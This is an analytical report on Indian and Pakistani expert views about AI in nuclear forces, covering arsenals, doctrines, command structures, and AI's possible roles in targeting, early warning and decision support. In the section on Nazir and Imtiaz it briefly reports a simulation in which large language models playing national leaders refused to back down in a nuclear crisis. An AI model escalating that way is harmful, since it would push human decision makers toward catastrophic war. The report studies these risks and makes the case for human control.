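# South Asian expert views on AI in Indian and Pakistani nuclear forces

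## The two nuclear forces and the places where AI could enter

India and Pakistan are neighbours that both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and have since built arsenals of similar size. They have fought several wars, mostly over Kashmir, and exchanged missile and air strikes as recently as May 2025. Since the late 2010s, a fairly small number of Indian, Pakistani and foreign analysts have studied how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect a crisis between them. The term AI loosely covers computing techniques for tasks that once required human thinking, such as finding a missile launcher in a satellite photograph. There is no public evidence that either country lets a machine decide on a nuclear launch, so most of the debate concerns the systems that support that decision by finding targets, reporting attacks and advising leaders.

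### The arsenals

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that India had about 190 nuclear warheads and Pakistan about 170 in January 2026. Neither government publishes a count. India's total had grown by ten in a year, while Pakistan's had not changed. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, also put India's total at about 190, with more than 160 of those warheads for launchers already in service. Hans Kristensen leads the counting for both organisations, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent counts would be.

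| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 48 warheads for Jaguar and Mirage 2000 jets | 36 warheads for Mirage III and V jets |
| Land-based missiles | 104 warheads on 88 launchers; ranges from 250 km (Prithvi-II) to over 5,000 km (Agni-V) | 126 warheads on 126 launchers; ranges from 70 km (Nasr) to 2,000 km (Shaheen-II) |
| Sea-based missiles | 12 warheads for the submarine-launched K-15 (700 km) | None in service; the Babur-3 cruise missile (450 km) is in development |
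| Other stored warheads | About 26 | About 8 |
| Total | About 190 | About 170 |

The totals are close, but the two forces differ in their targets and missiles. India is the main target of every Pakistani weapon. India also has China as a nuclear rival, and nearly half of its land-based warheads (48 of 104) are on Agni missiles that fly more than 3,000 km, much farther than an attack on Pakistan requires. Kristensen and Korda think India's investment in longer ranges is aimed at China, but that the rivalry with Pakistan still strongly influences Indian planning. The Agni-V can also carry up to three warheads, each for a separate target. Pakistan has tested a missile of this kind, the Ababeel, but had probably not deployed it by January 2026.

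The aircraft on both sides, and several of the missile types, can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Specialists call this a form of entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share bases, sensors, missiles or networks, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Even very good AI image analysis cannot determine from a picture of a Babur cruise missile which warhead is inside.

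### When each side says it would use them

India has a policy of no first use, a promise to use nuclear weapons only in reply to an attack. According to The Pioneer's *India deployed nuclear warheads, claims SIPRI*, India would retaliate after a nuclear attack on its territory "or on Indian forces anywhere", which covers a Pakistani nuclear strike on Indian troops who had crossed into Pakistan. However, the Indian government's 2003 statement of its doctrine keeps open the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. India describes its posture as credible minimum deterrence, a force just large enough to make retaliation believable, and it promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. The stated doctrine was unchanged in June 2026, according to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026).

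Pakistan makes no promise against using nuclear weapons first. Its officials were vague about this for years, until Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises the country's nuclear command, told a seminar in Islamabad in May 2024 that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy" and repeated the sentence for emphasis. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) discuss this position alongside Pakistan's doctrine of full spectrum deterrence. Under that doctrine, Pakistan wants nuclear weapons of every yield and range, from battlefield weapons to missiles that can reach the far end of India, so that it can respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional invasion as well as to a nuclear attack.

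The invasion that Pakistani planners have in mind is called Cold Start, an alleged Indian plan for quick conventional thrusts into Pakistan, shallow enough that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons. Kidwai described it in 2015 as eight or nine brigades, some 32,000 to 36,000 troops, moving within two to four days. Pakistan's response is the Nasr, which has a range of 70 km. If both countries followed their stated doctrines, an Indian advance would lead Pakistan to fire a small nuclear weapon at the troops, and India would answer with the massive retaliation it threatens. Analysts on each side doubt parts of the other's account. Some Pakistanis do not believe India's promise, and those doubts shape much of what they write about AI.

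### Who can give the order

India's Political Council, a civilian body chaired by the prime minister, authorises nuclear use, and a military organisation called the Strategic Forces Command carries it out, according to *India's Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*, a paper from the Indian think tank IMPRI. Under the 2003 statement, an Executive Council led by the national security adviser gives the Political Council information and carries out its directives.

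Pakistan gives the decision to the National Command Authority, a body of senior ministers and military commanders chaired by the prime minister. Its secretariat is the Strategic Plans Division, which the military runs. According to a former director there, whom Kristensen and colleagues quote, the division writes doctrine, plans operations, controls the movement of all nuclear forces and transmits the order for nuclear use. Any AI that entered Pakistani nuclear command would almost certainly go through this division.

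The uniformed side of this structure changed in November 2025, when the 27th amendment to Pakistan's constitution abolished the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff and created a Chief of Defence Forces, a post that the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, also holds. The amendment also created a Commander of the National Strategic Command, who brings the nuclear forces of the army, navy and air force under one headquarters. General Aamer Raza became the first commander on 24 July 2026. On 20 August both houses of parliament changed the nuclear law to match, according to The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026). The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) gives the joint chiefs chairman's place to the army chief and adds the new commander as a member.

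Observers disagree about what this has done to civilian authority. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) found that Munir would exercise full command over the Strategic Plans Division. In The Quint's *Pakistan military restructure puts nuclear command under tight control* (2026), two retired Indian generals predicted that civilian oversight would become merely informational. An Asia Times article argued instead that the prime minister still chairs the authority and that centralised control is unchanged. Asia Times has the better legal case, since the August text keeps the prime minister as chair. But the law also reserves both new military posts for army generals, and the prime minister appoints the strategic commander on the army chief's recommendation. How freely a prime minister could overrule the army chief in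 a crisis would depend on practice, not statute. In practice, a Pakistani prime minister would see an AI system's assessment, if at all, after the army had handled it.

Even basic facts about Pakistan's National Command Authority, such as whether it has met, can be hard to establish. Pakistan has used the body's meetings as a signal. In February 2019, after Indian aircraft bombed a site near the Pakistani town of Balakot, a senior official announced a session and told India, "I hope you know what the [National Command Authority] means". On 10 May 2025, during fighting with India, the prime minister reportedly called another meeting. The defence minister then told Pakistani television that no meeting had taken place.

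### Warheads kept apart from missiles

Both countries are reputed to have stored warheads and launchers separately in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda judge that Pakistan still does. Samar Mubarik Mund, a former director of Pakistan's National Defence Complex, said in 2013 that a warhead is kept in three or four parts at three or four locations and that crews assemble it "only at the eleventh hour". His statement is old, and it is hard to reconcile with the Nasr, a missile meant to stop tank columns within days of an invasion. The Nasr's warhead would have to be near the front before then, so separate storage may end early in a serious crisis.

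India appears to be moving away from the practice, for two technical reasons. It has begun putting missiles in canisters, sealed launch tubes that can hold a missile for long periods with its warhead fitted. It also sends nuclear-powered submarines on patrol, and a submarine at sea cannot collect warheads from a depot. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) saw signs that India was "pre-mating" some warheads, or joining them to missiles in advance. By January 2026 Kristensen and Korda thought, though with "considerable uncertainty", that India might occasionally be sending out one submarine with about 12 warheads. India has not acknowledged doing so.

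When a warhead is stored in pieces, people need time and vehicles to ready it after a launch order, and a fully automatic system would have nothing to fire. Russia and the United States, by contrast, own nearly all of the world's 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert. India's 12 warheads at sea, if they exist, are about 6 per cent of its arsenal. Readiness is increasing, though, because each canister or patrol removes some of the delay.

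### Four places for AI

Arguments about AI in nuclear forces go wrong most often because the writers have different systems in mind. AI could enter these forces in four places, each with different risks.

Surveillance and targeting take place long before any decision to launch. Surveillance (also called ISR, for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) means watching the other side with satellites, aircraft, drones and other sensors. AI can search far more images and signals than human analysts could, merge data from several sensors, and flag what has changed since the previous day. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher in Brussels, describes the consequences in a chapter of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Topychkanov 2020), a SIPRI volume on South Asia. Better detection makes mobile launchers and submarines harder to hide, and better guidance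 lets conventional weapons destroy hardened launchers that previously only a nuclear weapon could destroy. Both make it easier to carry out a counterforce strike, an attack on the other side's nuclear weapons or their command system. The potential victim then worries about its second-strike capability, the ability of its nuclear forces to survive an attack and retaliate, and if it expects to lose its weapons, it has a motive to use them early.

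Early warning means detecting and assessing an incoming attack before it lands. AI might distinguish a real missile from a false signal faster than a human crew, or it might mistake one for the other. Such a mistake would be most dangerous under a policy of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on a report of attack before any warhead has landed. Missiles between India and Pakistan could arrive within minutes, leaving little time to catch an error.

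Software can also provide decision support, which means sorting data and offering assessments or options to a human who decides. It would be part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures, sensors and links through which leaders learn of an attack, decide, and order or withhold nuclear use. The human may trust the software's output more than it deserves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Verbruggen also lists the opposite fault, trusting sound software too little. She worries about pace as well, because faster military options leave civilian leaders less time to think. As early as the Gulf War of 1990–91, planning software sharply cut the time needed to deploy forces.

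The last place AI could enter is the launch order itself, where a machine could give the order or set off a launch without one. Every reading of human control, the principle that people and not machines decide on nuclear use, rules this out. Texts differ on whether it rules out anything else. Saalman's (2026) *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* reports that the 2022 US policy keeps a human involved in actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which covers warning and advice as well as the order. Other statements mention only the decision. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* found that states generally agree on the principle but have no agreed definition of it.

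When South Asian experts write about AI in nuclear forces, they mostly mean surveillance and targeting, early warning, and decision support. They use the term "nuclear forces" broadly. Topychkanov counts command systems, early warning and surveillance as "nuclear weapon systems" along with warheads and missiles, and treats long-range precision missiles, armed drones and missile defences as relevant non-nuclear weapons. Under this definition, a writer can accurately report that AI is entering India's nuclear forces even if no AI software is connected to a warhead.

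Accounts of what AI does in nuclear command today rely mostly on inference. Kristensen and Korda report an assumption that, across all the nuclear-armed states, AI mainly helps with maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and has no main role in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. Their source is Saalman's study, which covers China, India and the United States but not Pakistan. For India, Saalman found little official information on nuclear command, and officials were reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI. Most of the AI she could document was in surrounding activities, such as manufacturing nuclear-capable missiles. So there is no evidence of automated launch, but there is little evidence of any kind.

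Most of these arguments end in a claim about strategic stability, a condition in which neither side has reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. Some authors also require the absence of an arms race. Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns pressure to strike first once a crisis has begun. The SIPRI volume defines strategic stability slightly differently, as states' confidence that no adversary could undermine their nuclear deterrent. Under that definition, AI that doesn't work very well can still damage stability if the other side believes it works.

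### How the debate began

India raised concerns about automation in nuclear command before it had a declared arsenal. In January 1988 K. N. Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that command and control systems "stand in danger of becoming increasingly automated". Singh mentioned satellites, sensors and "fifth generation computers", a 1980s term for machines meant to reason. India had exploded one nuclear device, in 1974, and the warning was about the superpowers. Ten years later India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, and the warning applied to them too.

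Little followed for a long time. Experts on South Asia argued at length over whether Cold War ideas of strategic stability suited the region at all, and left AI to people who studied the United States, Russia and China. SIPRI tried to fill the gap with a two-year project on machine learning, autonomy and strategic stability. It held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, and another workshop in New York, according to the project's final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues. The South Asian workshop took place in Colombo on 25 and 26 February 2019, and the Balakot air strike happened on its second day.

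The papers from Colombo became the 2020 volume that Petr Topychkanov edited. Its eight essays fall into three parts: what military AI can do, what it might do to strategic stability in South Asia, and what could reduce the danger. In the last part, one essay argues for a legal ban on autonomous weapons, while another argues instead for confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of tests, that lower the chance of misreading the other side. Topychkanov thought a regional dialogue was fairly realistic because China, India and Pakistan had experience of Track II dialogue, which is unofficial talks among experts and former officials of rival states.

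The contributors did not endorse the view that AI could cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future, though most agreed that it could affect strategic stability. They based that judgement on how little military AI India and Pakistan had in 2020, so it is now dated. Two of the contributors were Indian, two Sri Lankan and three European or Russian. Only one, Saima Aman Sial of the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, was Pakistani, so readers cannot tell from the volume how far Pakistani experts agree with one another.

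Indian scholars object to the label "South Asia" because it suggests a closed contest between two states and leaves out China, India's larger nuclear worry. Topychkanov concedes that the term suits Pakistan's India-centred doctrine better than India's position.

Topychkanov observes that scholars in India and Pakistan generally avoid studying possible nuclear use, accidents or security breaches in their own countries, because the work may look like exposing a vulnerability. Official secrecy adds to this gap. Pakistan has never disclosed the size of its arsenal and does not regularly publish its doctrine, so details tend to come from retired officials speaking for themselves. Kristensen and colleagues warn that Indian official statements about Pakistan's weapons are often politically motivated and that the press in both countries embellishes. They rely instead on satellite images, which often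 cannot show whether a base has a nuclear role. The resulting literature is lopsided. A Pakistani analyst, for example, will write in detail about what Indian AI might do to Pakistan's missiles but say very little about how a Pakistani warning system might fail.

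## Pakistani analysts: Indian AI threatens the survival of Pakistan's deterrent

Most Pakistani writing on military AI is about targeting. On this view, India could endanger Pakistan without automating any of its own nuclear command. It would only have to get much better at finding Pakistani missiles, because a country that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them early. Saima Aman Sial made this argument in her chapter of Topychkanov's 2020 edited volume. Later Pakistani authors have extended or qualified it, or turned to other dangers. Some Indians share the worry. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* lists threats to second-strike survivability among four ways AI could undermine deterrence.

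### Sial's argument in 2020

Sial begins with the border that India and Pakistan share. At such close range, nuclear forces are hard to hide and easy to strike with either conventional or nuclear weapons. Pakistan protects its missiles by moving and hiding their launchers. It has no nuclear-armed submarines in service to fall back on, so its second-strike capability depends heavily on India not knowing where the launchers are.

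AI could reduce that ignorance. Sial expects it to improve India's surveillance and its automatic target recognition, which is software that picks out objects such as missile launchers in sensor data. She argues that better detection, combined with accurate conventional missiles, would raise fears of a pre-emptive strike, especially in a crisis. She does not try to settle whether the software could really find mobile missiles. The same fears could arise at sea, where unmanned underwater vehicles might hunt the submarines that states have treated as their safest deterrent. She concedes that this may be some way off in South Asia, but thinks the pace of arms transfers to India makes it worth watching.

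Other Indian weapons add to the threat. India has put BrahMos cruise missiles on its Su-30 fighters and is extending their range, which lets it strike deeper inside Pakistan. It has bought five regiments of the Russian S-400 air defence system for $5.2 billion and is developing two ballistic missile interceptors of its own. Missile defence is far more useful against the few missiles that survive a first strike than against a full salvo. In March 2019 India also shot down one of its own satellites. Sial concludes that India will be able to attack Pakistan's military satellites and intercept its long-range missiles.

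This evidence varies in strength. A satellite follows a predictable orbit, so hitting one is easier than stopping a missile launched without notice. Sial also treats India's release of 104 satellites from one rocket as evidence that it could put several warheads on one missile, although aiming warheads at separate targets is harder than releasing satellites. The Agni-V has since confirmed her view that India was moving toward multiple-warhead missiles.

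She thinks Pakistan would respond by investing in defences or in more mobile launchers that can avoid detection, and by keeping its forces readier to fire. She calls Pakistan's 2020 posture, in which warheads were stored separately, recessed deterrence. If both countries moved "from deterrence to readiness", leaders would have less time to decide on a first strike. In her example, a crisis begins when India destroys a Pakistani military satellite. Pakistani commanders would then have reason to ask whether their missiles would be attacked next and whether it was safe to wait.

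The Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS), where Sial worked in 2020, has since reached the same conclusion for a different reason. CISS (2026) expects a more operational Indian nuclear posture to push Pakistan towards higher alert in crises and create a "use-it-or-lose-it" dilemma. It attributes these risks to India's deployment of weapons, with or without AI.

Past crises offer little support for the idea that fear for its deterrent would lead Pakistan to raise its nuclear readiness. Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, which examines Pakistan's signalling in crises up to 2025, finds no nuclear signals truly intended to show preparations for use. Pakistan could raise readiness without announcing it, however, and in those crises it could be fairly confident that its launchers would survive. Still, nobody has yet documented the change in Pakistani behaviour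 that Sial predicts.

She cautions that each side's beliefs about the other's AI may shape its posture more than the other's actual capabilities, and that secrecy on both sides makes this worse. Proof that Indian software works badly would therefore not refute her argument. If beliefs matter more than capabilities, Pakistani analysts who overstate what India can do could also help cause the instability they warn about. A paper announced by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes a related problem as a "strategic assurance dilemma". With AI, a state learns more about what its rival can do but becomes less sure why the rival acts as it does, so even restraint can look like preparation.

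Sial fears that human leaders will make a bad decision in a hurry because they think their weapons are about to be destroyed. She considers it unlikely that Pakistan would give AI the launch decision, and expects political leaders to keep it even though they would have less time. The Friday Times, a Pakistani publication, reports that Pakistan took the same position in a paper for the Conference on Disarmament. Sial also sees benefits in AI, such as better processing of early-warning radar signals and quicker detection of intruders in command networks.

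### What later authors changed

Mirza and Mujahid (2025), in *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan*, describe the problem as a security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own protection, the other feels less safe and arms in turn, and both end up worse off. They think AI has started such a spiral, with India leading and Pakistan following on a policy of "quid-pro-quo". They report that India has deployed 140 AI-based surveillance systems along its borders with Pakistan and China, and they cite a global index of AI capacity that ranks India 10th and Pakistan 76th. They also fear that India, with its much larger economy, could exhaust Pakistan by drawing it into a costly race.

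The theory fits their case less well than they suggest. They say a security dilemma has three preconditions: no authority above the two states, an accumulation of power, and no malicious intentions on either side. In India and Pakistan they find mistrust, an accumulation of weapons and the restraining effect of nuclear deterrence. They never show that malicious intentions are absent, and elsewhere they write that India is trying to dominate the region. This matters for the whole Pakistani argument because reassurance could slow the race if India is arming out of fear, but would do very little if India is preparing to disarm Pakistan, as Sial's account of Indian doctrine implies.

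Zafar Khan, who heads a think tank in Quetta, disagrees with Sial about how much AI would help an attacker. His talk at an Islamabad conference appears in CISS's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Emerging Technologies*. He agrees that AI could tempt India to strike first and could feed an arms race, but he writes of the "illusion" of pre-emptive strikes. He argues that the wars enthusiasts cite as quick victories for new technology, such as Azerbaijan's defeat of Armenia, did not involve two nuclear powers, and that human commanders, ground troops and artillery still decided them. In his view, India's 2019 air strike at Balakot failed despite India's conventional superiority. He also expects each new technology to lead to a counter-technology, so Pakistan could go on dispersing and concealing its weapons. He suggests that AI-enabled weapons may even end up favouring the defender.

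If Zafar Khan is right, Pakistan has time to adapt, and rushing to higher readiness would be a mistake. But his evidence is no more direct than Sial's. He describes his remarks as grounded in academic literature and conceptual frameworks, and he offers no test of Pakistani countermeasures against Indian sensors. It is reasonable to guess from history that technology will produce a counter to every threat, but the counter may not arrive before the next crisis.

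Sial later shifted her emphasis from hidden launchers to false information. In an undated commentary on the CISS blog, she discusses forged audio of leaders, cyberattacks that create false warnings, and the BrahMos missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in March 2022. The missile flew 124 km through Pakistani airspace before crashing. She argues that the result could have been catastrophic if Pakistan's air defences had been able to respond autonomously. Pakistan is not known to have such a system.

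Her treatment of the 2019 crisis also changed. In 2020 she wrote that information manipulation had contributed to escalation after a bombing at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir. In the commentary she calls this "AI-powered disinformation" but offers no evidence that AI was responsible. Another of her examples did not require AI. During the 2008 Mumbai attacks, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister reportedly telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened military action. AI may make such deceptions easier and more convincing.

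Two other Pakistani researchers, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), focus on how software affects the people who read its output. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes three ways an unintended war could start. The first is disinformation. They report that fake audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated during the May 2025 fighting. The second is opacity. If a model tells an official that a launch is 94 per cent probable and nobody can reconstruct its reasoning, the official has no good way to challenge the number. The third is what they call "synthetic foresight". If a war-gaming program recommends a pre-emptive strike in six simulations out of ten, planners may rely on that figure in a real crisis. Sial had already noted in 2020 that such a program would deserve little trust, because no war between two nuclear-armed states has ever gone nuclear and there is hardly any data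 to build it on.

Nazir and Imtiaz support their case with a simulation in which three large language models played national leaders in a nuclear crisis and none chose to back down under acute pressure. This is a reason to keep such models away from launch decisions, but neither India nor Pakistan is known to use them that way. Nazir and Imtiaz also cite an Indian officer's claim that a targeting system used in May 2025 was 94 per cent accurate, and infer that one strike in seventeen might be wrong. That inference holds only if the figure measures how often strikes hit the right target and nobody checks the software's output, and the article establishes neither condition.

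These authors all rely mainly on published material. Mirza and Mujahid list expert opinions and strategy documents among their sources, but they cite books, press reports and official papers and report no interviews of their own. None of the authors cites anyone who has operated an Indian targeting system or planned a Pakistani dispersal.

Khan, Mir and Abbas (2026) surveyed 59 Pakistani specialists for *Marka-e-Haq*, a CISS study that takes its title from Pakistan's name for the May 2025 conflict. More than 83 per cent thought that emerging technologies, a category that included AI, drones and cyber operations, were destabilising. Asked how, 64 per cent chose ambiguity about the other side's actions and 59 per cent chose reduced decision time. Only 44 per cent chose improved targeting and surveillance, the mechanism at the centre of Sial's 2020 argument.

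The survey's organisers call reduced decision time the "primary escalation driver". Of the 35 respondents who chose it, 11 (31 per cent) rated the risk of a major crisis within two years as high, against 4 of the 24 (17 per cent) who did not. These numbers are too small to rank causes, and the organisers, who selected the respondents themselves, acknowledge that the sample is not statistically representative. Still, the survey shows that many Pakistani specialists have other fears about these technologies besides the loss of their missiles.

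### AI in Pakistan's own forces

Sial writes that Pakistan's fear of an Indian first strike creates a need for better early warning and faster decisions, and that machine learning could help with both. Her main example of an existing system is the Strategic Command and Control Support System at Pakistan's National Command Centre. She quotes a 2016 essay that describes it as "fully automated" and says it gives decision makers round-the-clock awareness of all strategic assets, with central monitoring and control of deployments.

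Engineers would also call a system "automated" if it used ordinary software to collect position reports from missile units and display them on a screen. No public source shows whether this system uses machine learning. As described, it tracks Pakistan's own weapons but does not detect an Indian attack or recommend a response, and nothing in the description suggests that it can order a launch.

Sial's only first-hand evidence is of a more modest use of AI in a nuclear organisation, for physical security. On several visits to the Strategic Plans Division, she saw fingerprint readers, retina scans and facial recognition software controlling who could enter sensitive sites.

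The armed services have been more open about their research centres. The air force opened its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing (CENTAIC) in 2020. According to Mirza and Mujahid, it works on big data, machine learning and sensor fusion (combining readings from several sensors into a single picture). It also runs a programme in cognitive electronic warfare, in which software helps analyse and counter enemy radar and radio signals. In 2022 the army set up a Cyber Command that includes a Centre for Emerging Technologies. Neither centre has a publicly known role in nuclear command.

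Mirza and Mujahid cite an Indian analyst who believes Pakistan used cognitive electronic warfare in its air operation of February 2019. CENTAIC opened more than a year later, so if the analyst is right, the capability came from somewhere else. They also write that Pakistan is believed to have used it effectively in May 2025, but they don't say who believes this or why.

Drones make up most of the rest of their list. It includes Chinese CH-4s, an agreement to build 48 Wing Loong IIs jointly with China, Turkish Akincis, and the Pakistani-made Shahpar II, which they say can take off, land and attack targets autonomously. They also describe three nuclear-capable missiles, the Ra'ad, Shaheen-III and Ababeel, as AI-enhanced. They say the Shaheen-III uses "AI and other cutting-edge technologies" but never explain what the AI does. The Friday Times quotes an Islamabad institute's report that makes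 a similar claim based on multiple warheads and terminal guidance. These features are not evidence of AI, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both of them decades before modern machine learning.

Official silence leaves room for such claims. The commentator in The Friday Times could not recall any press release on AI from the Pakistani military's media wing, which comments often on other subjects, and argued that this secrecy is destabilising. Sial's reasoning about perception supports that argument. If Pakistan fears Indian AI partly because it cannot see it, India has the same reason to assume the worst about Pakistani AI.

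### Does India want a first strike?

The argument is most alarming if India intends to destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons before Pakistan can use them. Sial states that Indian doctrine has shifted towards counterforce and pre-emption. Other Pakistani writers cite the 2014 election manifesto of India's ruling party, which suggested revising nuclear doctrine. The News International adds that in 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, made the no-first-use commitment "subject to circumstances". Zafar Khan reads remarks by Shivshankar Menon, a former Indian national security adviser, as a sign that India might strike first in some situations.

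Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang, two scholars based in the United States, offer the most developed version of this claim. In their Belfer Center policy brief, *India's New Nuclear Thinking*, they argue that India has incentives to develop forces that could neutralise Pakistan's arsenal. Pakistan's threat of nuclear first use limits India's freedom to retaliate with conventional forces after a terrorist attack, and a disarming capability would restore some of that freedom.

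Indian critics reply that this evidence is thin. At a debate summarised in Carnegie India's *India and Counterforce* (2020), Rajesh Rajagopalan of Jawaharlal Nehru University argued that it consists of statements by mostly retired officials and scattered pieces of technology, and that India's arsenal is too small for a counterforce first strike. K. Sundarji, a former Indian army chief, had earlier dismissed disarming first strikes between small nuclear powers as "think-tank myths" (quoted by the Stimson Center). An article published by the World Economic Forum (2019) calls counterforce a fantasy because it requires perfect intelligence and retaliation would be devastating even if only a few weapons survived.

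The numbers support Rajagopalan on nuclear weapons. India has fewer warheads for its land-based missiles than Pakistan has land-based launchers, and it needs some of those warheads for China. It could not hit every launcher unless it caught many of them parked together. But this does not fully answer Sial, who also worries about conventional precision missiles. India can build those in larger numbers, and using them against Pakistani launchers would not break its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistani analysts also expect AI to give India something closer to perfect intelligence.

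On the public evidence, India is acquiring weapons that would be useful in a first strike, but no document or serving official has disclosed a decision to carry one out. A weaker version of the Pakistani argument is consistent with this evidence. Pakistan might see Indian AI and precision weapons as a disarming capability whether or not India intended them as one, according to a passage from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quoted in The Friday Times. Pakistan would then have a reason to raise its readiness simply because it could not rule out an attack. This claim is easier to defend than Sial's statement about Indian doctrine, and it is enough to support most of her conclusions.

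### Does Pakistan only react?

Nearly all of this literature describes Pakistan as responding to India's actions. General Sahir Shamshad Mirza (not the academic Mirza), then chairman of Pakistan's joint chiefs of staff, told the CISS conference that Pakistan's strategic perception "emanates solely from what India does – and does not do". Khan and colleagues likewise treat Pakistan's deterrence posture as a response to instability, but they did not test that assumption. They asked whether Pakistan should change its posture, and 85 per cent said yes, but the variables they list do not include whether the posture itself raises the risk of escalation. All 59 respondents said populism in India made escalation more likely, but the study has no matching question about Pakistani politics.

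Some of the Pakistani evidence contradicts the premise. Mirza and Mujahid write that Pakistan was the first country in South Asia to test a missile with multiple warheads, and that buying Akinci drones put it ahead of India in drones. A defender of the premise could fairly answer that multiple warheads are a reply to Indian missile defence, but India also has to plan against the missile, whatever Pakistan's motive.

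The Indian reply begins earlier, with how crises start. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood, a former Indian diplomat, describes a sequence of terrorist attacks followed by Indian military retaliation and escalation. India blames Pakistan for such attacks, and Pakistan denies responsibility. Clary and Narang's account also conflicts with the Pakistani premise, because they treat Pakistan's first-use threat as a cause of India's interest in counterforce. Pakistani analysts would say that the threat exists only because India has the stronger conventional army, which is also a serious argument. Neither side identifies an original cause that the other would accept. But if Pakistani choices influence Indian ones at all, the response Sial foresees, with more mobile launchers and forces readier to fire, would give India another reason to improve the surveillance that Pakistan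 fears.

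## Indian analysts: AI should advise, and India faces two nuclear rivals

Pakistani analysts mostly write about what India could use AI to find and destroy. Indian analysts write more about what role AI should have in nuclear command, and they generally argue that it should inform leaders' decisions but not make them. Many also reject the assumption that India builds military AI with only Pakistan in mind.

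### Planning against China as well as Pakistan

Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat work at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, and Patil previously worked at India's National Security Council Secretariat. In *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks* (2025), they describe India as the only major nuclear-armed state that has active border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. In a follow-up ORF article, *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), they point to the 2020 clash with Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley and the four-day conflict with Pakistan in 2025. They conclude that India has to keep pace with both rivals.

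Indian military think tanks argue for AI in similar terms. CENJOWS (2026), a centre for joint warfare studies in New Delhi, imagines a conflict in the Himalayas or the Indian Ocean, where satellites, drones, radars and cyber networks would produce more data than people could process. Those settings fit a war with China at least as well as one with Pakistan. CLAWS (2026), the Indian Army's think tank, calls military AI a strategic necessity and cites heavy American and Chinese investment in it.

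This directly affects arms control. Suppose India and Pakistan agreed to limit AI that picks out missile launchers in satellite images. Pakistan could not check whether India had switched off such software for its western border while keeping it for its northern one. India would have to give up the capability altogether, while China, which is well ahead of India in military AI, gave up nothing. China could also supply Pakistan with the surveillance that Pakistan had promised not to build. In Topychkanov's 2020 volume, Kritika Roy, then at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, already described the closer partnership between China and Pakistan as a growing Indian concern.

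The argument that India faces two nuclear rivals is strong against limits on what India may own. It is much weaker against agreements on how India and Pakistan treat each other, such as notice of missile tests or a shared promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because these would not weaken India against China. The argument also does not reassure Pakistan, because software that India buys to watch Chinese launchers can search for Pakistani ones too.

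### "Suggestion, not action"

Patil and Rawat wrote their 2025 brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts based in Seoul. They accept that AI has uses in nuclear command. It could process sensor data quickly in a crisis, improve early warning and reduce false alarms, which would make an accidental launch less likely.

Patil and Rawat begin by separating automation from autonomy. An automated system reacts to events in a way its designers fixed in advance. Missile interceptors and perimeter alarms have worked like this for decades without AI. They put the Soviet "Dead Hand", a semi-automatic system for retaliating after an attack, in the same category. An autonomous system, as they use the term, also interprets events by sorting and identifying what its sensors have picked up and offering a first conclusion about what it means. Autonomy worries them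 more because it takes over part of the judgement that leaders should exercise. They add that nobody has a method for testing whether machine learning is safe and reliable enough for nuclear weapons.

From this they derive a rule for nuclear forces, "suggestion, not action", under which AI may advise leaders but must never act for them. They argue that machines follow a script or a fairly linear path to a decision, while a person can consider the wider context and look for a way to de-escalate. They also trust the restraint that leaders have learned over decades of nuclear crises, though they admit that luck helped. In conventional war, by contrast, they think restricting autonomy could slow a force down and make it lose the initiative.

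The rule clearly forbids a machine from launching a weapon, but it gives less guidance on the systems India is more likely to buy. Patil and Rawat's definition of autonomy includes software that sorts data and offers a first conclusion, so a system that only makes suggestions can still carry the risk that worries them. For example, an Indian leader might receive a program's assessment that Pakistani launchers have left their garrisons and that an attack is likely. The leader would still decide, but on the basis of facts the program had selected and interpreted. Patil and Rawat recommend protocols for keeping people in the loop, but they do not explain how a leader with only a few minutes would check the assessment.

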